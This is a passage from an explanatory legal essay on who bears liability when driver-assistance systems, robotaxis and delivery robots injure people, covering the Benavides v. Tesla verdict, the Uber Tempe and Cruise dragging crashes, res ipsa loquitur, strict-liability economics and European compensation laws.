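| Failure to warn, in strict liability | Inadequate warnings that caused the harm | Went to the jury |
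| Manufacturing defect | A fault in McGee's particular car | Bloom dismissed it for lack of evidence |
| Negligent misrepresentation | False statements that the plaintiffs had relied on | Bloom dismissed it because they had not relied on any |
| Punitive damages | Clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence or intentional misconduct | Went to the jury |

The misrepresentation claim failed because neither victim had read Tesla's advertising or its manual. But Florida courts let a bystander sue over a poor warning to somebody else, so the plaintiffs could still argue that Tesla had failed to warn McGee. Bloom thought the messages on McGee's dashboard were closer to instructions than warnings because they didn't mention the danger of ignoring them. The manual did mention death and injury, but McGee had never read it, which would normally have ended the claim. Bloom let it continue because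 the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made the manual too hard to find on the car's touchscreen.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict*. Tesla's share comes to about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

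The jury found that a defect in Tesla's product was a legal cause of the harm. It did not decide an ordinary negligence claim against the company, although the law firm Hanson Bridgett loosely describes Tesla's share as negligence. Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The second test is close to the reasoning behind the Hand formula, but the first is quite different. To award punitive damages, the jury also had to find conduct considerably worse than ordinary carelessness. Its verdict therefore implies serious fault, but it does not establish how much driver monitoring reasonable care requires.

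The victims' status as bystanders helped their claims. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% to blame would have recovered nothing. McGee's fault did not defeat the claims of people who were only standing by a parked car, but it did limit what Tesla had to pay them. His share of the compensation was about $86 million, and the plaintiffs had already settled with him for an undisclosed sum. A bystander can therefore win against the maker and still not receive most of her compensation if the driver has little money or insurance.

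In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to remove the punitive damages or cut them to three times the net compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total Tesla owes from $243 million to roughly $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August,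 and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

### Tesla's best arguments

Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding in the dark, holding down the accelerator and looking at the floor. It said that "no other car in existence" would have stopped while its driver pressed the accelerator, and that tests of the most advanced cars of 2019 showed none could have avoided a crash at his speed.

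This is a strong answer to the claim that the car should have braked by itself. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore never conclusively said that the emergency braking should have worked. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in support of Tesla, adds that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind might hit it. But the argument doesn't address the other alleged defects. A longer lockout, or a block on using Autopilot on that road, would have taken effect long before McGee dropped his phone.

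Tesla also relied on the state of the art, meaning what was technically possible when it made the car. Under Florida law, a design is judged by that standard, not by later knowledge. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' experts never identified a 2019 car that combined restrictions on location, cameras to monitor the driver and braking for hazards outside the lane. The lack of a car with all three doesn't show that each feature was impossible on its own. Bloom pointed to evidence that other manufacturers had avoided the alleged dangers and that Tesla could have done so too. Tesla's existing software could already detect inattention and lock a driver out, so a longer lockout would presumably have cost little.

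Causation is probably the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. McGee said he knew that the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to notice a stop sign. Drivers without Autopilot have also run the sign at that junction. But McGee described Autopilot as a "copilot" that he expected to avoid crashes, and a driver who has to steer has a good reason not to reach for the floor at 62 mph. Nobody can know what he would have done without Autopilot, and jurors often have to decide such questions on what seems more likely.

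Tesla's broadest argument was that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that large verdicts would lead carmakers to drop such features. This argument deserves some weight if driver assistance prevents injuries overall. But the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and attentive drivers, which would preserve most of the benefit.

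Tesla may have a better chance of reducing the punitive damages. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because the evidence indicated that the features were state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom thought she had fuller evidence, particularly on what Tesla knew. Tesla argues that the two cases are materially identical and that Bloom had to follow *Banner*.

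Tesla also wants a new trial because the jury heard about chief executive Elon Musk's predictions, other crashes and the company's handling of the car's data. Two days before the crash, Musk had said that human intervention would soon make Tesla's cars less safe. His remarks are relevant to whether an ordinary driver would overestimate Autopilot, although there was no evidence that McGee had heard them. According to Electrek, Tesla had denied that some of the crash data existed, but an outside researcher managed to recover it, and Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations in October 2025.

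### Defence verdicts and settlements

Tesla won two jury trials in California in 2023. In one, Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a kerb in Los Angeles and injured her. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that they blamed driver distraction because Tesla had warned drivers about the system, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Hsu was the driver, so her inattention counted against her.

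The other case, *Molander*, came from a 2019 crash that killed Micah Lee, the driver of a Model 3, and seriously injured his two passengers, including an eight-year-old boy. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that it wasn't clear Autopilot was on. The jury had to decide only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering, not whether the overall design encouraged drivers to be inattentive. It found no such defect, so the passengers lost even though they had done nothing wrong.

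Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a concrete barrier on a California highway while he was playing a game on his phone. Under the draft in Trellis' *Special Verdict Form*, jurors would have decided whether the car had been as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when "used or misused" in a reasonably foreseeable way. Inattention would therefore not automatically have defeated the claim if Tesla should have expected it. Tesla settled in 2024, just before the trial.

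Tesla settled two more cases in 2026. In the first, Johna Story had stopped to help at the scene of a crash in Arizona in 2023 when a Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit and killed her. Full Self-Driving is a more capable system, but it still requires the driver to watch the road. Sun glare may have affected the car's cameras. Story was as clearly a bystander as Benavides Leon, and a trial might have shown how a jury divides blame when the driver has not overridden the system. In the second case, Genesis Mendoza died in California in 2023 when his Model S hit a parked fire truck.

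The facts of a crash can also differ from the first reports. After a crash in Katy, Texas, that raised similar questions about Tesla's driver assistance, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator. This finding weakens any claim that the automation caused the harm but may not defeat it, since McGee had also been pressing the accelerator.

Jury trials are rare for Tesla because its crash cases often end in dismissal or settlement, as Fortune (2025) reported. A settlement compensates the family and removes both sides' risk of losing at trial, but it produces no finding about the design and no reasoning that another judge can use. The cases that reach trial may also be a misleading sample if companies settle the ones they most expect to lose. The Benavides verdict does not bind other juries. An Eleventh Circuit decision on whether the design claims were legally sufficient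 would carry more weight, though the court would apply Florida law.

### When the supervising human is prosecuted

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Vasquez was employed to supervise an experimental system, whereas McGee was an ordinary owner using a finished product.

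The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detected Herzberg when the car was travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent but suppressed any hard braking for one second |
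| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took hold of the wheel at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of how she had been moving, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking. If the car had instead braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at roughly 16 mph, based on a simple calculation from those speeds. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, this system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

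Vasquez had been looking down for much of the trip, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two to one, and it did little to counter the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

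An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide but pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of her death, so no civil jury divided the blame between Vasquez and the company.

In *People v. Riad*, California prosecutors charged Kevin Aziz Riad, the driver of a Tesla that left a freeway on Autopilot in December 2019, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in another car. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

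Convicting the driver doesn't clear the company, because a criminal court decides whether the person on trial committed an offence and has no reason to assign anyone else a percentage of the fault. Both cases ended in pleas, so no jury considered how far the design had contributed. Convicting Vasquez may make other safety drivers more attentive, but it could not correct software that discarded a pedestrian's path or put the second person back in the car.

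### Sharing the blame and handing over control

Carmakers often argue that the driver is fully responsible because driver assistance requires constant supervision. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024), the law professor Cassandra Burke Robertson says this is neither the law nor fair. She argues that companies work hard to win people's trust in automation, and that a driver whose trust is misplaced may not be able to take back control in time. Ordinary product liability law could then make the company primarily liable, with a reduction for the driver's own fault. She also thinks shared liability is fairer because the person and the machine are driving together.

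The Benavides jury held both the driver and the company responsible but gave the driver twice the company's share. That seems reasonable for someone who was speeding and had ignored so many warnings. A driver who kept to the limit and looked away for two seconds would deserve a smaller share. Under Robertson's approach, drivers may watch less carefully if they expect the company to pay, but they would still face their own share of the damages, possible prosecution and the danger to themselves. The company, meanwhile, can improve every car at once with a software update.

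Widen and Koopman, who proposed treating the computer as a driver, would not let anyone blame the human for at least ten seconds after a request to take over, so a company could not escape liability by returning control just before a crash. At 62 mph, a car covers about 900 feet in ten seconds. McGee had only about 150 feet when Autopilot switched itself off. A ten-second rule would excuse him for failing to respond to that alert, but not for his earlier inattention, since he was supposed to be watching throughout.

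Some rules already allow time for a handover. Under a United Nations regulation used in Europe for automated lane-keeping, if the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will protect the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The protection lasts until the period for taking over ends. It does not cover drivers using assistance systems such as Autopilot, who remain responsible the whole time.

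Ten seconds is a compromise, because someone who has been reading may need longer to understand a complicated junction and someone already watching the road may need only two. A fixed period is easy for courts to apply, but it protects bystanders only if the machine either keeps driving safely until the human is ready or stops safely.

### What the cases require of a design

WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, expects future cases to depend less on whether the driver made a mistake than on whether the manufacturer did enough to anticipate it. The facts of these cases suggest several design duties, though no court has set out a list of them.

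| What went wrong | What a careful maker would do | The equivalent for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on a road the manual excluded | Block the feature where it isn't meant to work | Refuse routes that nobody has approved |
| McGee cleared a lockout by shifting into park and back | Make repeated inattention lead to longer suspensions | Take a remote operator off duty after repeated missed alerts |
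| The steering continued after he overrode the speed control | End the assistance, or warn loudly and repeatedly, when the driver disables part of it | Show clearly which functions the robot still controls |
| The car detected hazards without sounding an alarm | Alert the human even if the software isn't sure enough to brake | Send the operator the right camera view at once |
| Uber's software delayed hard braking and had no working backup | Keep an independent emergency brake | Fit a bumper switch that stops the motors |
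| Uber left one person to watch alone | Test how long people can really stay alert | Limit the number of robots per operator |

A maker would still have to weigh the cost and side effects of each measure. If an alarm sounded for every uncertain object, people would soon learn to ignore it, and a car that suddenly stopped steering when its driver touched the accelerator could cause a crash. The longer lockout is easier to justify because it costs little and affects only drivers who have repeatedly failed to pay attention.

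A sidewalk robot moving at walking pace can usually stop within a metre or two and ask for help while standing still, whereas a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. The robot's maker therefore has less excuse for relying on a sudden handover to the operator. But stopping is dangerous in some places, such as crossings and kerb ramps, so the robot should get the operator's attention before entering them.

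If a remote operator failed to intervene before the robot hit Perez, the company's logs could show whether an alert appeared, how many other robots the operator was watching, and how much time was left to react. An operator who ignored a clear alert for ten seconds would bear much of the blame. But if the alert came half a second before the collision, the operator could have done almost nothing, and the case would depend on the company's decision to rely on a person who had no time to act.

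## Proving fault when nobody was driving, and liability without fault

A driver using Autopilot is supposed to watch the road, so a court can ask whether he did. When a car or delivery robot drives itself, an injured bystander has to find carelessness either in the machine's movements or in decisions people made months earlier.

### A car accused of careless driving

On 7 December 2017 a Chevrolet Bolt was driving itself along Oak Street in San Francisco when it hit Oscar Nilsson's motorcycle. He fell and hurt his neck and shoulder. Cruise, a company owned by General Motors (GM), was testing the car with a backup driver inside. Nilsson sued GM, alleging that the car itself drove negligently. He did not blame the backup driver.

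Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) describes this as probably the first such accusation in an American court filing. The Bolt had started to move left into a gap in heavy traffic, then returned to its own lane when a minivan ahead slowed and the gap began to close. Meanwhile, Nilsson, who was riding between two lanes, had accelerated into the space the Bolt was leaving. The police blamed him for passing on the right when it wasn't safe.

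Most scholars had expected product liability claims against driverless cars, but Nilsson pleaded only negligence. This let him point to the swerve, as he would have done with a human driver who changed lanes and came back without looking, and say nothing about software. *If Your Car is the Driver, Who is Liable?* (Nilan Johnson Lewis, 2018) predicted that later claimants would add strict liability for defects.

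It also had a weak point, which is that an employer is liable for an employee's careless driving because the law attributes the employee's negligence to the employer. A car is not a person, so a judge might have required Nilsson to show that somebody at GM or Cruise had designed, tested or supervised it carelessly. Widen and Koopman's proposal for a "computer driver" would remove this difficulty. No judge had to resolve it in Nilsson's case because the parties settled within five months. They planned to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which means he could not bring it again. GM admitted no fault, according to Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018).

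### The pedestrian under the Cruise taxi

The crash Koopman and Widen described, in which a taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit the pedestrian and fled, and then a Cruise taxi with nobody inside ran her over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

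| Time from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 seconds before | The pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal, with the taxi approaching at about 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 seconds before | She left the taxi's lane. It had accelerated to about 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hit her in the next lane |
| 0.78 seconds before | She came into the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
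| 0.25 seconds before | The taxi's software ordered it to steer and brake |
| Impact | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her |
| 1.78 seconds after | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 seconds after | It began pulling over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet |

The taxi pulled over because its software had wrongly registered an impact on its side. The software was designed to respond by reaching a "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for a stop out of the way of traffic. The taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet, but the woman's body made a wheel spin, and the software responded to the loss of control by slowing the taxi to a stop.

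Cruise then made its position much worse. The next morning, its staff tried to show regulators a video of the whole event, but technical trouble cut off the part showing the dragging, and nobody mentioned it. That afternoon the company sent NHTSA a written report that also left out the dragging. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about it by then, according to Koopman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

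NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years, provided Cruise kept to the agreement. California's utilities regulator separately alleged a 15-day cover-up, which exposed the company to up to $1.5 million more in penalties (Fortune, 2023).

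Both penalties were for what Cruise reported, not for how its taxi drove. The pedestrian settled for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Fortune (2024), so no court decided whether the company had been careless toward her.

### What courts have decided since

Jenifer Hanki was cycling in a marked San Francisco bike lane on 16 February 2025 when, she says, a passenger opened the rear door of a stopped Waymo taxi in front of her. She alleges that a second Waymo had moved into the lane and left her no way round. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1537*, she says the first car was stopped in a prohibited place and gave its passenger no warning. Her *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025) alleges negligence, strict product liability and intentional battery. The battery claim will be hard to prove because Waymo presumably did not intend for anyone to hit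 her.

An earlier ruling about Uber may help her. Stephenson, in *Judge Rules that Uber and its Drivers Can't Put Cyclists in Danger*, reports that a San Francisco judge found that Uber and its drivers owe cyclists a duty of care when choosing where to let passengers out. Stephenson's firm represented the cyclist, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. But if the duty covers the choice of stopping place, it should arguably still apply when software makes that choice.

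| Case | Injured person | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson v. General Motors | Motorcyclist | Settled in 2018 without a ruling on fault |
| Cruise dragging | Pedestrian | Settled; penalties for misreporting only |
| Hanki v. Waymo | Cyclist | Allegations; no ruling found |
| Perez v. Starship | Pedestrian | Allegations; no ruling found |
| Suit against Avride | Cyclist | Allegations; no ruling found |
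| Wilkins v. Cruise | Passenger | The appeal court sent the claim to arbitration in 2026 |

No American court appears to have decided whether a humanoid robot, a sidewalk robot or a driverless taxi from Waymo, Zoox or Tesla was careless toward a bystander. The 2025 verdict in *Benavides* concerned a car whose driver was supposed to be watching the road.

*Wilkins* did not reach the question of fault either. Gino Wilkins worked for Cruise and was hurt while riding in one of its cars. LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026) reports that the court enforced the arbitration agreement because the company's app had given him clear enough notice of its terms. Arbitration is private, so it produces no public precedent. A pedestrian who has never used the app has not accepted its terms, so bystanders may bring most of the cases that establish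 the law. A company could still try to enforce its terms against a pedestrian who had recently ordered a ride or a meal from it.

### From logs to a finding of fault

A claimant's lawyer should first make sure that the evidence survives. Raw camera and lidar files are very large, and an operator may routinely overwrite them. Soon after the accident, the lawyer can write to the company and ask it to keep those files, the record of what the software detected and ordered, the remote operator's messages, the map and the vehicle's settings. Koopman found no mention of a methodical effort at Cruise to preserve this kind of material, apart from a download of the vehicle's data. If a company deliberately destroyed evidence, an American court can let a jury assume that the evidence would have counted against the company. Video from somebody else's camera is valuable too, as Perez's case shows.

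Logs can also show that a witness was wrong. After Joshua Brown's Tesla hit a truck in Florida in 2016, the truck driver implied that the car had been going more than 85 mph. According to Casey, the car's data showed that it was going 74 mph. The data also showed that Brown had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute period in which he was supposed to keep his hands on it.

The next step is to establish what the machine sensed and when. "The robot didn't see her" could mean that no sensor covered the spot, that a camera recorded her but the software didn't recognise a person, or that the software recognised her but predicted her path badly. Each explanation points to a different precaution. In the Cruise case, the pedestrian's lower legs were visible to one of the taxi's cameras throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. A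 better camera would probably have changed nothing, so her lawyers would have done better to examine how Cruise trained the software and what the company allowed the car to do after a collision.

The logs should also record the software version, because the version in use today may behave differently. Engineers can run the recorded sensor data through an earlier or later version to see whether it would have braked sooner, which is useful evidence of causation. But once a car brakes sooner, its position changes, and the recording no longer matches what its cameras would have captured. From that point the experts need a simulation, and the two sides will argue about its assumptions.

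Only then can anyone compare the machine's behaviour with a standard. The Cruise crash contains at least three decisions that a court could judge.

| What the taxi did | What to compare it with | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Sped up while a pedestrian was crossing its lane | California's rule that drivers must slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk | Below the standard, though Cruise could deny that this caused the later impact |
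| Took about half a second to order braking after she entered its lane | An attentive human driver | Probably no breach, though a faster machine was possible |
| Moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping | An attentive human driver | Below the standard |

Koopman criticises Cruise's technical investigators for changing the standard of comparison, treating the taxi at different moments as a superhuman driver, an ordinary one and an immature machine that couldn't have been expected to do better. A court can avoid this by comparing the taxi with a careful human driver throughout and treating a machine's faster reactions as evidence of what was feasible. In this case, the investigators accepted that the taxi would have avoided the impact if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane.

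The pull-over is the easiest of the three to judge. The investigators wrote that an attentive driver would not have continued without finding out what had happened. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the taxi could have waited for a remote operator's confirmation. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, so waiting would have blocked traffic for perhaps a minute. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for blocking traffic, which may explain the design, but a short delay matters far less than the risk of driving over someone.

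### When the accident is evidence of negligence

Few claimants will have two published investigations to work from. *Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a court infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it. In *Byrne v Boadle*, an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The man couldn't show what anyone inside had done wrong, but the judges held that the fall itself was evidence of negligence.

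Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, the claimant usually has to show that such accidents ordinarily result from negligence and that the defendant, rather than the claimant or a stranger, was probably responsible. A jury may then infer negligence, and the defendant can offer evidence to rebut it. Nearly every American state recognises the doctrine, though Casey notes that South Carolina does not. American product liability law has a similar rule for inferring defects.

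Casey argues that courts should apply res ipsa loquitur, which lets juries infer negligence from the accident itself, to robots. Claimants wouldn't need to find the faulty line of code if the logs showed what the robot did and ruled out other causes. Claimants have already used the doctrine in cases about aircraft autopilots, lifts and cars that accelerated by themselves. If the cause remains unknown, the inference puts pressure on the company to explain the accident, since it has the records and the engineers. If the company can't explain it, Casey would let juries hold it liable.

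This argument fits Perez's fall well, because nothing visible in the video explains why the robot reversed. Careful drivers sometimes hit children who run out between cars, so the argument is a poor fit for the Santa Monica collision.

The strongest objection is that a robot may fail even though everyone was careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful companies' robots have one unexplained collision per million trips and careless companies' robots have five. If careless companies run 20% of all trips, the chance that a given unexplained collision involved one of them is

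(0.2 × 5) ÷ (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 56%,

which is just enough to make carelessness more likely than not. If they run only 10%, the chance falls to 36%. As an industry improves, the bare fact of a collision therefore says less about fault. The details can restore the inference, since reversing twice toward the same person is probably much more typical of a badly tested robot than of a well tested one.

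It may also be unclear whose negligence to infer. One company may have built the robot, another may run it, and a third may employ the person watching its video feed. If a court requires proof that one defendant had sole control, each can blame the others.

Casey's evidence that fault is easy to assign is weaker than he suggests. By September 2018 California had recorded at least 120 collisions involving automated vehicles, 86 of them in autonomous mode, and he says the authorities allocated blame in every case. By his count, the automated system was at fault in only two of the 86. But the manufacturers filed the collision reports, and the Cruise case later showed how much a report can omit. Many of the human errors were also obvious, such as driving into the back of a stationary car.

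Letting a jury hold a company liable whenever the company can't explain its neural network is close to strict liability, but a company with good records of testing and monitoring can still win.

### How much a machine is used

If the law comes that close to strict liability, it may be simpler to drop the requirement of fault. The usual economic argument, which Steven Shavell set out in 1980, is that negligence law controls how carefully people do something but not how much they do it. A company that has taken reasonable care isn't liable for the injuries that extra trips cause, so negligence law gives it no reason to make fewer trips.

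The invented delivery fleet makes three million deliveries, and the injuries that remain after the company fits the better sensor cost an average of 60 cents per delivery. Suppose half of those deliveries are worth $1.00 more than the customer's next best option, and the other half are worth 30 cents more.

- **Under negligence**, the company owes nothing for the remaining injuries and makes all the deliveries. The less valuable half produces benefits of $450,000 and injuries costing $900,000.
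- **Under strict liability**, each delivery costs the company 60 cents more, so it drops the less valuable half. Everyone together is $450,000 better off.

A court could in theory reach the same result in negligence by asking whether each trip was worth making. Courts rarely ask this, because they would have to decide how much a customer valued having a meal delivered.

The calculation assumes that the customer's next best option harms nobody. If she switches to car delivery, and careful drivers don't pay for the 70 cents of injuries that each car delivery causes, replacing 1.5 million robot deliveries adds $150,000 of harm and loses the $450,000 of benefits. Strict liability for robots alone can therefore push customers toward a more dangerous alternative. Abbott proposes rewarding safer machines with a negligence standard because of this concern.

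### Making the manufacturer pay for what is left

*Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) and a companion paper proposed a mixture of the two systems. An operator whose negligence causes an accident pays for it, and a negligent victim bears her own loss. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, however careful it was.

They reason that the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a robot, so it has to fall on someone who can improve the robot. Their example is a driverless car that has no data showing that a stretch of road is unusually slippery. Ordinary product liability would probably not treat the missing data as a defect. A manufacturer that has to pay anyway has a reason to let its cars share data about the road. Operators and pedestrians still have reasons to be careful, because their own negligence would cost them money.

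The scheme also makes dangerous robots more expensive to buy, because the manufacturer has to cover the expected claims. But if buyers make a single payment, the price doesn't reflect how much they use the robot. A restaurant that runs its robot 16 hours a day would pay no more than one that runs it for two. A charge per trip would correct that. Where one company both makes and runs the robots, as Starship does, the scheme amounts to strict liability with a defence for the victim's carelessness. Perez would have to show only that the robot injured her, and the company would have to show that she had been careless to use the defence.

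Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, defends a similar result on grounds of fairness. She argues that people owe one another human attention, which means noticing who is nearby, guessing what they will do and adjusting in time. In her view, someone who hands this work to a thing that can't do it, whether dynamite or an algorithm, wrongs the people put at risk, even if the choice is reasonable and the danger is low. She would therefore keep negligence where AI assists a person who remains in control, and apply strict liability where AI replaces the person.

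Her theory explains why a bystander might feel wronged by a machine with an excellent record. It is harder to accept that a tired driver glancing at his phone offers better care than a car with sensors facing every direction. The line between assisting and replacing is also unclear for a sidewalk robot whose remote operator monitors ten robots and can take over any of them. A company could keep a person nominally in control just to qualify for the more lenient rule.

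### Whether strict liability would hold back safer machines

Guerra and colleagues warn that, in extreme cases, a badly chosen liability rule could end a technology. That would be a serious loss if the machines are safer than people. How real the danger is depends on how much safer they are.

To take an invented figure, suppose that human drivers are legally at fault in 60% of their injury crashes, and that each injury costs the same. Drivers then pay for 60% of the harm from their crashes, while the party strictly liable for a machine pays for all the harm it causes. That party still pays less than the drivers the machine replaces if the machine's injury rate is below 60% of theirs.

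| Machine's injury rate, compared with human drivers | Payments, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| 18% (Waymo's reported figure) | 18 ÷ 60 = 30% |
| 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 80 ÷ 60 = 133% |

Under strict liability, a company with Waymo's record would pay far less than the drivers it replaced, even if it also paid for crashes other drivers caused, as the first row assumes. A newcomer whose cars are only 20% safer than people would pay a third more than the drivers it replaced. That could delay a real improvement in safety, although a temporary subsidy or a limit on insurance premiums could help the newcomer without leaving injured pedestrians to bear the cost.

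Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* argues that companies should accept this responsibility voluntarily, and that Waymo has avoided a verdict like *Benavides* because it did so. Hanki's suit suggests that accepting responsibility in principle does not prevent disputes about a particular crash.

Casey opposes both a blanket safe harbour for machines that pass a safety threshold and a wholesale move to strict liability. He thinks ordinary fault rules, helped by logs and inference, are adequate. This seems right for crashes with a clear cause, but it offers less to someone hurt by a carefully built robot for reasons nobody can discover.

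### Compensation laws already in place

American law leaves most of this to the courts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in May 2026 that Congress had passed no liability statute for self-driving cars. Tennessee's automated vehicle statute refers liability back to product liability law, common law and other applicable law. Europe has moved further from fault-based liability, in several ways.

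| Law | Who pays a bystander | What she has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Usually the manufacturer | A defect that caused her injury |
| German road traffic law | The vehicle's keeper, normally through an insurer | That the operation of the vehicle injured her |
| British law on automated vehicles | The vehicle's insurer | That the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself |

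The new EU directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so robots already on sale by then stay under the old rules. It expressly treats software as a product. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by their later updates or by their failure to supply safety updates, which removes much of the difficulty of holding them liable for defects that didn't exist at the time of sale.

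The injured person must still prove a defect, but the directive makes that easier. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances, which resembles *res ipsa loquitur*. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. In most member states, it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

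The directive does little about careless operators that didn't make the robot. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have covered them by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a person's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims against operators still depend on each country's law.

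German law makes the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually whoever runs it at their own expense, liable for injuries from its operation without proof of fault. The main exception is force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural event. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment, but the law doesn't normally hold a child under ten responsible in a motor accident. A nine-year-old hit in the same way as the girl in Santa Monica could recover in full without anyone deciding whether 17 mph was too fast. Liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is capped at €5 million, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm.

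The keeper's strict liability may not cover sidewalk robots, because it generally excludes vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h. The exclusion doesn't apply to vehicles that legally qualify as autonomous and are driving themselves, but a small delivery robot may not have the approval needed to qualify.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A victim's carelessness still reduces her damages. The Act leaves courts to decide when a vehicle has "caused" an accident, which could be difficult if a cyclist runs into a car that stopped suddenly. It covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves, so a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot would have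 to rely on negligence or product liability.

### What care still decides

Even under the British rule, the insurer may have to prove a defect or negligence to recover its money from the manufacturer. By then the injured person has her compensation, and two companies with lawyers and engineers can argue about the software. That is much fairer than leaving Perez to argue with Starship. The standard of care still matters for the victim's share of the blame, punitive damages and a regulator's decision to suspend a fleet.

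Payment alone is also an unreliable guide for engineers, because it comes after the injury and doesn't identify the missing precaution. Damages don't always match the harm either. A large part of many awards is for lost earnings, so a company that cared only about its expected payments would have less reason to protect a retired pedestrian than a young surgeon. German law caps total damages, and some people never claim. A duty to take reasonable care is owed to all these people before anyone is hurt, whatever their injuries would cost the company.
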